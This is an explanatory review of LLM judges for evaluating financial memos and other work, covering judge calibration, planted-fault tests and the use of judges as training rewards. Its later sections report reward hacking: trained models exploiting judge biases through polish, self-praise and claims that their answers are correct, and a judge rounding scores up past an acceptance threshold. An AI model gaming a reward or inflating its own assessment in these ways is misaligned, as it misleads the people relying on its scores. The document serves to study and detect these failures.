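*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge's scores for radiology reports with experts' assessments. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each report against a correct reference report, with up to ten scored examples in the prompt. Experts had counted the errors in each report in one collection, RadEval, and had given each report an overall score in the other, RaTE-Eval. The table shows Kendall's tau between the judge and the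 experts.

| Examples in the prompt | Tested on RadEval | Tested on RaTE-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.359 | 0.445 |
| 3 random, from RadEval | 0.373 | 0.479 |
| 10 random, from RadEval | 0.405 | 0.490 |
| 3 random, from RaTE-Eval | 0.341 | 0.485 |
| 10 random, from RaTE-Eval | 0.349 | 0.487 |
| 10 from RadEval, plus descriptions of error types | 0.445 | 0.453 |
| 4 from RaTE-Eval with planted errors | 0.444 | 0.410 |

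The source of the examples mattered more than their number. On RaTE-Eval, three random examples did nearly as well as ten. RadEval's examples helped on both collections, while random ones from RaTE-Eval helped only on RaTE-Eval.

The last row comes closest to testing deliberately bad memos as anchors. The four examples with planted errors helped considerably on RadEval, where the experts had counted errors, but hurt on RaTE-Eval, where they had judged overall quality. The judge may have learned from the examples to look for errors, but not how much each error should lower the score. If so, a bad memo needs both an expert's score and a description of its fault to be a useful anchor. This trial and Lail and Markham's both measured how well the judge ranked the work, so neither shows whether anchors lower an inflated average.

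### RAND's attempt to match expert grades

The RAND study *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested more elaborate ways of aligning a judge with experts. It used four sets of expert-graded work: school essays, answers to biology questions, logs of AI agents trying to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The simplest judge received a single rubric, the experts' own where one existed, and gave a score in one step.

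The alternative most similar to anchoring used DSPy, a program that searches for the instructions and worked examples that minimise a judge's error on a practice set. The table shows how far the judge's grades were from the experts' on average, as a percentage of the scale.

| Work graded | GPT-4.1: plain rubric | GPT-4.1: DSPy | GPT-4o: plain rubric | GPT-4o: DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.4 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 33.3 |
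| Biology answers | 12.0 | 12.2 | 13.1 | 28.3 |
| DNA orders | 3.8 | 18.8 | 4.5 | 18.8 |
| Harmful requests | 9.8 | 46.9 | 10.5 | 13.8 |

GPT-4.1 wrote the practice answers, each intended to deserve a certain score, and the researchers kept only those that a second model, o4-mini, gave the same score. An expert then reviewed the set and corrected grades that seemed wrong. Dev and colleagues suspect that DSPy fitted the prompt too closely to these answers. On the DNA task, four of the five judges had exactly the same average error afterward, which would happen if the new prompt made them give nearly every log the same score.

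This suggests that a bank shouldn't have a model invent its anchors and their scores. It doesn't show that real memos scored by experts would make bad anchors, because DSPy changed the instructions and the examples together. Having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail was also risky, raising GPT-4.1's error on the harmful requests from 9.8% to 43.6%.

Some extra structure helped weaker judges. Checking one required item at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%. But with only the plain rubric, GPT-4.1's essay grades were about 3 percentage points closer to the experts' than three administrative assistants' grades were, at less than a thousandth of the cost. A bank could start with its experts' own rubric and add anchors only if they improve the judge's scoring of separate memos.

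### Correcting scores after the judge has finished

A bank can also leave the judge alone and correct its scores afterwards. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 memos an average of 84. Experts score a random 50 of them, and on those 50 the judge's scores exceed theirs by 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The corrected average for all 1,000 memos is 84 − 15 = 69. Because the experts checked only 50 memos, this figure is uncertain:

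standard error = 12/√50 ≈ 1.7

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 65.6 to 72.4. The 50 memos have to be a random sample, because if the experts checked only memos that looked suspicious, they would probably overestimate how much the judge usually over-scores.

A lenient judge can still make an estimate of the average score more precise. If the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15, an average based on their 50 scores alone has a standard error of 15/√50 ≈ 2.1. Using the judge's scores for the other 950 memos reduces it to 1.7. This works only if the amount by which the judge over-scores varies less from memo to memo than the experts' scores do.

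Subtracting 15 points from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, as a uniformly stricter prompt would, so any polish-dependent leniency remains.

A large standard deviation can indicate this problem. If 30 of the 50 memos were plain and had an excess of 5, and the other 20 were polished and had an excess of 30, the average excess would be 15 and its standard deviation about 12. These are the same figures as before, but now all the variation comes from polish. The bank could subtract 5 points from plain memos and 30 from polished ones. If the judge gave the sound, plain memo 75 and the faulty, polished one 80, the corrected scores would be 70 and 50, the same as the experts' scores. The bank would need a reliable way to tell polished memos from plain ones. If polish raises the scores of faulty memos more than those of sound ones, the correction would also lower the scores of sound, polished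 memos too much.

Bologna and colleagues combined three judges' scores in a regression fitted to 500 radiology reports with expert scores. On new reports, the regression's Kendall's tau with the experts was 0.489, compared with 0.463 for the best single judge and 0.480 for a simple average of the three. Adding the judges' error counts to the regression raised its tau to 0.509. With only one judge's score as input, a linear regression with a positive slope would rescale or shift the scores without changing the order of the reports.

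Any correction can go out of date when the judge, its prompt or the mix of memos changes. Payzun and colleagues recommend using a fixed version of the judge and documenting its prompts. A bank that did this would also know when it needs a new sample of expert scores.

### How to write a deliberately bad memo

A deliberately bad memo should look as professional as a good one but contain one serious fault. Experts first check the good memo for mistakes, because any they miss would confuse the results. The writer then introduces the fault with a single change, keeps the headings, tone and length the same, and records where the fault is. Finally, experts score the new version to establish how many points a judge should deduct for the fault.

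The valuation memo could have any of these faults:

| Fault | What the memo does | What the judge needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount rate | Uses 8% although the firm's policy sets 9%, and reports a value of $2,000m | The firm's policy |
| Invented source | Supports growth of 3% with a market report that doesn't exist | A way to look up the report |
| Contradictory conclusion | Values the business at $1,667m but calls a price of $1,900m cheap | Only the memo |

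The first fault gives the same wrong value as dividing by 0.05, since 100/(0.08 − 0.03) = $2,000m. But the memo's arithmetic is now consistent, so a judge can no longer catch the error by subtracting one rate from the other. Two faults can therefore be equally severe even though one is much harder to detect.

A fair test gives the judge the same material it will have in practice. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) paired correct and faulty records of AI systems working with patient data, covering eight types of clinical error. Judges needed to see the data the records system returned, because some errors did not show in the final answer.

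Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, made sure a careful reader could detect each error he planted in a research paper. He changed a claim in one part of the paper and left the evidence against it elsewhere. For example, the abstract might claim a 2.5-fold increase in speed while the results still gave 2.25-fold.

A judge shouldn't be able to spot planted faults from the way they were made. *FinVerBench* chooses at random whether to raise or lower a figure, so a model can't learn that errors always go in one direction. It also has a version that rounds altered figures to match the rest of the statement, since $1,041.37m would stand out among whole millions. A language model can plant the faults, but people should check them. When GPT-4.1 planted errors in radiology reports and checked its own work, an expert who read 100 of them still found six implausible.

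Some of the faults should be omissions. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) includes faults in which a financial statement is missing a whole row. In an investment memo, the writer could delete the sentence that says the company's main patent expires in four years. Judges may find omissions harder to catch than false statements. The judges that Bologna and colleagues tested caught most of the false findings planted in radiology reports, but they undercounted missing findings when there was more than one.

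### Low anchors, hidden tests and training examples

A bank can use a deliberately bad memo as a low anchor, as a hidden test item, or as training material for a judge, but it shouldn't use the same memo for more than one of these. A judge that has seen a memo with its correct score could pass the test without being able to find the fault. Two bad memos made from the same original are also too similar to use for different purposes, so the bank should assign each original to one use before planting any faults.

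A deliberately bad memo, used as a low anchor, shows the judge that professional-looking work can deserve 50 points. The bank should pair it with high anchors, because a low-scoring reference strongly pulled down some judges' scores. Training on bad memos could also teach a judge to resist polish, but Zhou and colleagues trained their judge on specially written bad answers and may have taught it to penalise polish instead.

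For a hidden test, the bank mixes bad memos with sound ones and doesn't tell the judge that any of them contain planted faults. It includes sound memos because a judge that failed every memo would otherwise get a perfect score. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* uses a prompt that tells the model the statement is incorrect and lists the possible types of error. That tests whether a model can locate an error when told there is one, not whether it would detect one without being told.

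Even a perfect result on a small test leaves a fair amount of doubt. Suppose a judge passes none of 60 bad memos. If its true false-pass rate is *f*, the chance of this result is (1 − *f*)⁶⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The judge might therefore still pass about one bad memo in 20. To lower this limit to 1%, it would have to reject all of 299 bad memos. If the judge passed 3 of the 60, the observed rate would be 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%. The calculation also assumes that the memos are independent, so 60 memos made by planting five faults in each of 12 originals would provide less evidence than 60 separate ones.

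Early tests were much smaller. The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an experiment by Liu and Shah in which language models found 7 of 13 errors planted in computer science papers. The sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 25% to 81%.

The test should record both the judge's score and whether the judge found the fault. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors planted in scientific papers, has models quote the faulty passage and checks the quotation against the planted error. Under this rule, a judge that marked a bad memo down for an unrelated reason, such as its font, would get no credit.

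A judge can also find a fault and still give too high a score. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a model judge audited research files and flagged one kind of planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but it didn't lower the relevant score as far as the rubric required. In 17 of the 23 files, it rounded the overall average up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance. The paper suggests having the model list its findings, then calculating the verdict from them by a fixed rule. If the rule capped the score at 50 for any material error, for example, a judge couldn't report the discount-rate error and still give the memo 74.

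### How well judges find planted faults

The most favourable result from finance comes from spreadsheets. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in expert solutions to financial modelling tasks. These included wrong starting values, fixed numbers in place of formulas and inconsistent colours. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also had the correct solution. It caught 50 of the 54 faults, including all 11 that concerned accuracy. Two of the four it missed were in colour schemes.

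Models are much worse at finding errors in financial documents when they don't have a correct version. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* uses 973 documents with 4,123 planted errors, which a model filtered and five experts then checked. GPT-4o found 57% of the errors that required financial reasoning, while human reviewers found 44%. But only 28% of the errors of this kind that GPT-4o reported were real, compared with 85% for the human reviewers. If a judge deducted points for every error it reported, a sound memo could lose as many points as a faulty one. Detection F1 also fell from 40% to 17% as documents grew from 2,500 to 50,000 words.

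Alharbi's judges found even fewer errors. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 machine-learning papers with 145 planted errors and found 12.1% of them. Telling the models to check claims against the results and figures raised this to 22.2%. Because they missed most errors, the models had little basis for separating good papers from bad ones. When they reviewed the unaltered papers and others from the same conference, working from the text alone, they gave every group an average score of 7.0 to 7.2 out of 10, from clear acceptances to papers that human reviewers had rejected with an average of 3.4.

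GPT-4o and the models Alharbi tested are now old, so newer judges may do better. But the gap between these results and *MBABench* also fits the earlier evidence that a correct reference helps judges far more than most other changes. For investment memos, there are mostly recommendations rather than experiments. Payzun and colleagues, for instance, warn that judges may reward plausible but wrong explanations. They recommend explicit rubrics and checks of agreement but don't report testing them. In the closest experiment, Chang and colleagues gave judges 50 wordy, confident and wrong explanations of trades, and the judges scored them very low.

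### Do judges learn only the planted faults?

A judge that catches planted faults may still miss natural ones, the mistakes that analysts and AI systems actually make. Yen and colleagues tested their judge on both kinds. On spreadsheets built by AI systems, it agreed with 92% of 408 expert verdicts, with a balanced accuracy of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.85. These figures imply that it was right on about 79% of cases with the rarer verdict and 97% of the rest. If "fail" was the rarer verdict, the judge missed about a fifth of the natural faults but only 7% of the planted ones. It caught some subtle natural faults, including a sum over the wrong quarters that happened to produce the right value.

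Real misstatements can also be more complicated than a single altered number. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses companies' original and restated accounts from US Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement cases. In these cases, management may have given a plausible but misleading explanation for false figures, so a model has to connect the figures, the explanation and the accounting choices. Strong models showed limited ability to do this. A judge that catches every wrong discount rate in a bank's test could still accept a misleading explanation of why profits rose.

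Training may make the problem worse. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* reports that fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's F1 by 10.7 points, but the benchmark's errors are planted, so the model may partly have learned what planted errors look like. Training on other financial tasks had inconsistent effects. Of two financial models based on Qwen2.5-7B, one was better at finding errors than the original (an F1 of 15.8% compared with 9.9%) and the other was worse (3.2%).

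Bologna and colleagues found that a specialised judge transferred poorly even without planted faults. They trained Qwen3-30B on expert scores from RaTE-Eval, and it reached a Kendall's tau of 0.578 on new reports from that collection, better than any other judge they tested. On RadEval, it reached only 0.185, about half GPT-4.1 mini's score there without any examples. Part of this drop may come from the difference between overall scores and error counts.

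A bank could test what a judge has learned by leaving one kind of fault out of its training. For example, it could train the judge on wrong discount rates and invented sources, then test it on those faults, on contradictory conclusions and on real memos in which experts have found mistakes. If the false-pass rate fell from 40% to 10% on the two kinds of fault used in training but stayed at 40% on the rest, the judge would have learned only to recognise those two kinds. If the rate also fell to 15% on the real mistakes, the judge would have learned a more general skill. Running the same test on a judge that had seen bad memos only as anchors would show whether anchoring transfers to new kinds of fault any better than training does.

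## What happens when a lenient judge supplies the training reward?

A model trained on a judge's scores learns to write whatever raises them. If the judge over-scores all work equally, the leniency does little harm, because training mostly depends on the differences between answers. But if it over-scores polished work in particular, the model learns to write more polished answers and improves less in substance than it could have. In medicine and science, several studies have found that the training judge's score rose while a stronger judge's score stalled or fell. No published study in finance appears to have compared a rising reward with expert grades.

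### From a rubric score to a reward

Many later studies build on the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For each question in medicine or science, a language model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers, and GPT-4o mini judged each one. In one version, the reward was the combined weight of the criteria an answer met, divided by the weight of all the criteria. In another, the judge read the rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

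The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward *r* with the others in its group:

*A* = (*r* − group average)/group standard deviation

*A* is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a group consists of the four versions of the valuation memo, with the invented expert and judge scores from earlier.

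| Memo | Experts' score | Advantage | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 70 | +0.78 | 78 | +0.42 |
| Correct, polished | 75 | +1.18 | 86 | +1.12 |
| Faulty, plain | 45 | −1.18 | 55 | −1.60 |
| Faulty, polished | 50 | −0.78 | 74 | +0.07 |

Training on the experts' scores would make both faulty memos less likely. The judge's scores give the polished faulty memo a slightly positive advantage, so training on them would make that memo a little more likely, despite its 20% valuation error.

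A judge that added 15 points to each of the experts' scores would also raise the group average by 15, so every advantage would stay the same. Writing the judge's score as *q* + *a* + *b·p*, the difference between one answer and its group average is

(*q* − average *q*) + *b*(*p* − average *p*)

The uniform excess *a* cancels, but the bonus for polish remains unless all the answers are equally polished. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property of GRPO when it removes some criteria from a rubric at random. As long as every answer in the group is scored on the same criteria, the total weight of those criteria cancels.

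Uniform leniency causes trouble when it pushes scores to the maximum. A model learns nothing from a group of answers that all pass or all fail. If each answer passes with probability *p*, the chance of this in a group of *G* answers is *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*). With a lenient judge that passes 90% of answers, the model would learn nothing from about 43% of groups of eight. In one *OPD Before RL* (2026) run, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups after 600 training steps, so the rubric could no longer separate them.

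### What a polish bonus costs in quality

A simple model shows how much quality a polish bonus can cost. Let a judge's score be

*s* = *q* + *b·p*

where *q* is now an answer's quality and *p* its polish, both independent standard normal variables. Polish is no longer just present or absent, and *b* is the bonus for one standard deviation of it, measured in standard deviations of quality. The model writes eight answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This is simpler than GRPO, but it creates the same pressure toward whatever the judge rewards.

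The variance of *s* is 1 + *b*². The highest of eight standard normal draws averages 1.42, so the winning score averages 1.42√(1 + *b*²). An answer with score *s* has an expected quality of *s*/(1 + *b*²) and an expected polish of *bs*/(1 + *b*²). Substituting the winning score gives

gain in quality = 1.42/√(1 + *b*²)

gain in polish = 1.42*b*/√(1 + *b*²)

| Bonus for polish, *b* | Gain in quality | Gain in polish | Rise in judge's score |
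|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 3.18 |

When *b* is 2, the judge's score rises more than twice as much as it would without the bonus, but quality improves less than half as much. A developer who watched only the score would think the biased judge trained the model better.

Quality still improves in this model because polish and quality are independent. If their correlation is ρ, the gain in quality becomes

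1.42(1 + *bρ*)/√(1 + *b*² + 2*bρ*)

With *b* = 2, a correlation of 0.5 between polish and quality raises the gain from 0.64 to 1.08, because polished answers then also tend to be good ones. A correlation of −0.5 reduces the gain to zero, and a more negative correlation makes quality fall. The correlation could be negative if memos have a length limit, because an executive summary could then take the space needed for a sensitivity analysis.

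In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a model began exploiting a judge's biases earlier when the rewarded feature had tended to appear in good answers at the start of training. The researchers had given the judge known biases, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words. On instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting favoured words around step 116 and self-praise, which was rarer in good answers, around step 478. A model may therefore first learn the kind of polish that accompanies good analysis, and it can then produce that polish without the analysis.

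The model also assumes that the judge makes no random errors. If the judge gave no bonus for polish but made random errors with a standard deviation of 2, the quality gain would still be 0.64, and polish wouldn't rise. A smaller-than-expected quality gain alone therefore doesn't show that a polish bonus caused it.

The bonus for polish can matter more as training continues, because answers may differ less in quality once the model has made the easy improvements. If the spread in quality halves while the spread in polish stays the same, a bonus of 1 has the effect of a bonus of 2. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude from a theoretical analysis that errors among the best answers do the most damage. A reward that correctly ranks only the top 10% of answers can guide training almost as well as a perfect one. For memos, this suggests that over-scoring hopeless work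 matters less than failing to tell an excellent memo from one that is merely well written.

### Financial models trained on judges' scores

The most informative finance study comes from the software company Intuit. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to advise businesses on raising their gross profit. The model wrote 12 recommendations for each business, and Claude Opus 4.5 checked them against ten yes-or-no criteria. These included whether the advice cited a figure from the accounts, quantified the expected impact and acknowledged the main risk. The judge also gave zero to any recommendation that could seriously harm the business.

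Training raised the model's average score from 8.46 to 9.51 out of 10, above Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But the judge that gave these scores also supplied the training reward, and the researchers accept that the 9.51 partly measures how well the model learned to write what that judge scores highly.

They therefore added a check that does not depend on how well the advice is written. Another language model matched each recommendation to one of 60 business actions, such as a price change. The researchers then used past company records to estimate each action's effect on gross profit growth, adjusting for the kinds of business that tend to take that action. By this estimate, training raised the average benefit by 34%, from 0.0170 to 0.0228, and cut the share of recommendations with a negative estimated effect from 19.4% to 15.5%.

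This is fairly good evidence that the model learned more than presentation. However, the check scores only the choice of action, so a recommendation with invented figures and faulty reasoning would do just as well if it matched a sensible action. The estimates also come from historical records rather than an experiment, and they exclude recommendations that matched no action.

For the five models other than the trained one, the judge's scores were a poor guide to estimated benefit. The untrained Qwen model received the lowest score from the judge but had the second-highest estimated benefit, while Claude Opus 4.5 received 8.98 and had a slightly negative estimated benefit. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.3 across these five models, too few to distinguish it from zero. Ben Shoham and colleagues leave evaluation by financial experts to future work.

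Training with a judge-based reward made almost no difference to scores on long research reports in *FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026). The reward put 60% of its weight on rubric criteria and 40% on a judge's view of the research process and the report's coherence and grounding. After training on 172 examples, the system's score on 400 financial research questions rose from 32.4% to 32.8%. The untrained score had a standard error of 0.8 points, so this gain could easily be chance. Experts had checked the questions and rubrics, but a Gemini model graded the reports.

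Zhang and colleagues found a larger gain in finance. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 1,147 financial prompts, with GPT-4.1 writing the rubrics and GPT-4.1 mini applying them. On the finance tasks from *PRBench*, the score rose from 0.17 to 0.27 with the initial rubrics and to 0.30 with rubrics that GPT-4.1 had refined by comparing strong, varied answers. They also trained for longer to study over-optimisation, where a model's reward rises while its true quality falls, and concluded that the refined rubrics reduce it. Professionals wrote the *PRBench* criteria, so these are more independent than the training rubrics, but a language model did the grading.

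*Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (2026) uses judges from three model families to supply a reward, but the judges score logs of a prediction system's behaviour, so the study provides little evidence about polished writing. None of these finance studies had experts grade the trained model's output, so they don't show whether a judge's score for financial writing can keep rising after experts stop seeing improvement.

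### Rewards that outran quality in other fields

Gunjal and colleagues had encouraging early results outside finance. Their rubric rewards improved performance by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on a judge's direct 1–10 scores. GPT-4o mini both supplied the reward and graded HealthBench, so its scoring biases could explain part of the HealthBench gain, but not the gain on the science test, where prose doesn't affect the score.

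Much of the benefit came from using a reference answer. In a further comparison on HealthBench, a model trained on direct scores reached 23.9%, or 31.7% when the judge was shown a reference answer. Training with rubrics written without a reference gave about the same result (32.0%). Training with rubrics written with one gave 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for human-written rubrics.

Later studies used stronger judges to check what the training judge was rewarding. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics. When GPT-4o mini was the training judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off.

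When GPT-4o mini was the training judge, the whole panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that it had newly marked as met since the previous check. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% without an upward trend. On the untrained model's medical answers, only 10.3% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts were wrong passes, so a test at that stage would have looked much less alarming. That figure is a share of all verdicts, not of newly met criteria, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Even so, a judge that seems adequate before training can evidently become much less reliable once a model has learned from its wrong verdicts.

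In about 36% of the wrong passes, the answer met only part of the criterion. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in the rest it accepted a related point in place of the required one. A memo could earn undeserved credit in all three ways. For example, if a criterion requires the refinancing risk and its effect on value, a confident paragraph about "a challenging refinancing environment" might earn the points without giving any figure.

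Yang and colleagues saw a similar divergence with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the independent one. On difficult medical questions, the score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Removing about half the criteria at random at each step, so that the same shortcut wouldn't always work, slowed the decline but didn't stop it. It raised Sonnet's scores late in training by 7 points in science and 2 in medicine.

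These studies don't isolate polish, but Wang and colleagues came close by adding one bias at a time to the same judge. Their model scored 42.8% on HealthBench before training. Ordinary rubric training raised that score to 47.4%, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1%. Bonuses for certain words and for a tone of blessing raised it only to 44.4% and 43.2%. The bonuses were artificial, and in two of the eight settings the model never learned to exploit them.

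Self-praise also appears without an artificial bonus. *OPD Before RL* found that a trained model could earn high scores by stating that its answers were correct. Scores fell when the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion. Similarly, a lenient judge might accept the sentence "This analysis addresses all material risks" in a memo as evidence that the analysis does so.

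### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves out important qualities. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after it was trained with their stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

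About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on verified correctness or on leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more wrong ones. The panel, which judged without a rubric, marked these answers down, although such judges might be expected to be more easily impressed by long, thorough-looking answers. The panel's members are also language models, so physicians might have preferred the longer answers. The researchers also ran each setting only once.

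Rubric training doesn't always lead to padding or misleading gains. In *Autorubric* (2026), answers became 33% shorter during training, although a check with a second judge was inconclusive. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) removed redundant and misaligned criteria from its rubrics and reports that the gains carried over to HealthBench's hard questions and to BiGGen Bench. The extent of these problems depends on the judge, the rubric and the length of training.

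### Checks to run during training

A second judge from another model family is the cheapest way to look for a divergence. Yang and colleagues ran theirs every 20 steps on questions outside the training set. It cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, which made it too expensive to use for every answer. They interpret changes in the gap between the two judges' scores rather than its size, because a uniformly lenient judge produces a constant gap.

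This check fails if the second judge also rewards polish. In the best-of-8 model with *b* = 2, quality rises by 0.64 and polish by 1.27. A second judge that ignores polish shows a gain of 0.64. One with a polish bonus of 0.5 shows a gain of 1.27, twice the true gain, and one with a bonus of 2 shows 3.18, the same as the training judge. A widening gap between the two judges' scores is therefore a useful warning, but a stable gap doesn't prove that quality is rising.

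Expert grading avoids a shared machine taste for polish, and Payzun and colleagues recommend periodic checks by experts when the financial use is high-risk. Suppose a bank has experts grade 50 memos from the start of training and 50 from a later point, without telling them which are which. If expert scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference is

15 × √(2/50) = 3 points

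Only a change of about 6 points or more would stand out clearly. Using the same prompts both times should reduce the error, because some companies are harder to analyse than others. Grading took 2.5 hours per task in *FrontierFinance*. At that rate, 100 memos would need 250 hours, so a bank could do this only a few times. Experts should mark accuracy separately from presentation, in case polish sways them too. A hidden test using memos with deliberate faults can run more often, because the faults are already known.

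To see what the model is learning to do, a developer can record length, headings, tables, confident phrases and claims of completeness at each checkpoint, then measure how they relate to the reward among answers to the same prompt. Suppose each extra heading is associated with 3 more points, and the average memo has gone from 4 headings to 9. Headings could then account for up to 15 points of the rise in reward. But memos with more headings might also contain better analysis, so the developer should have the judge score plain versions of some of the memos, as in the four-memo test.

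Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. It stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, while GPT-4o mini's reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use this signal to decide when to pay for expert grading, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric because it measures only how closely the model follows it.
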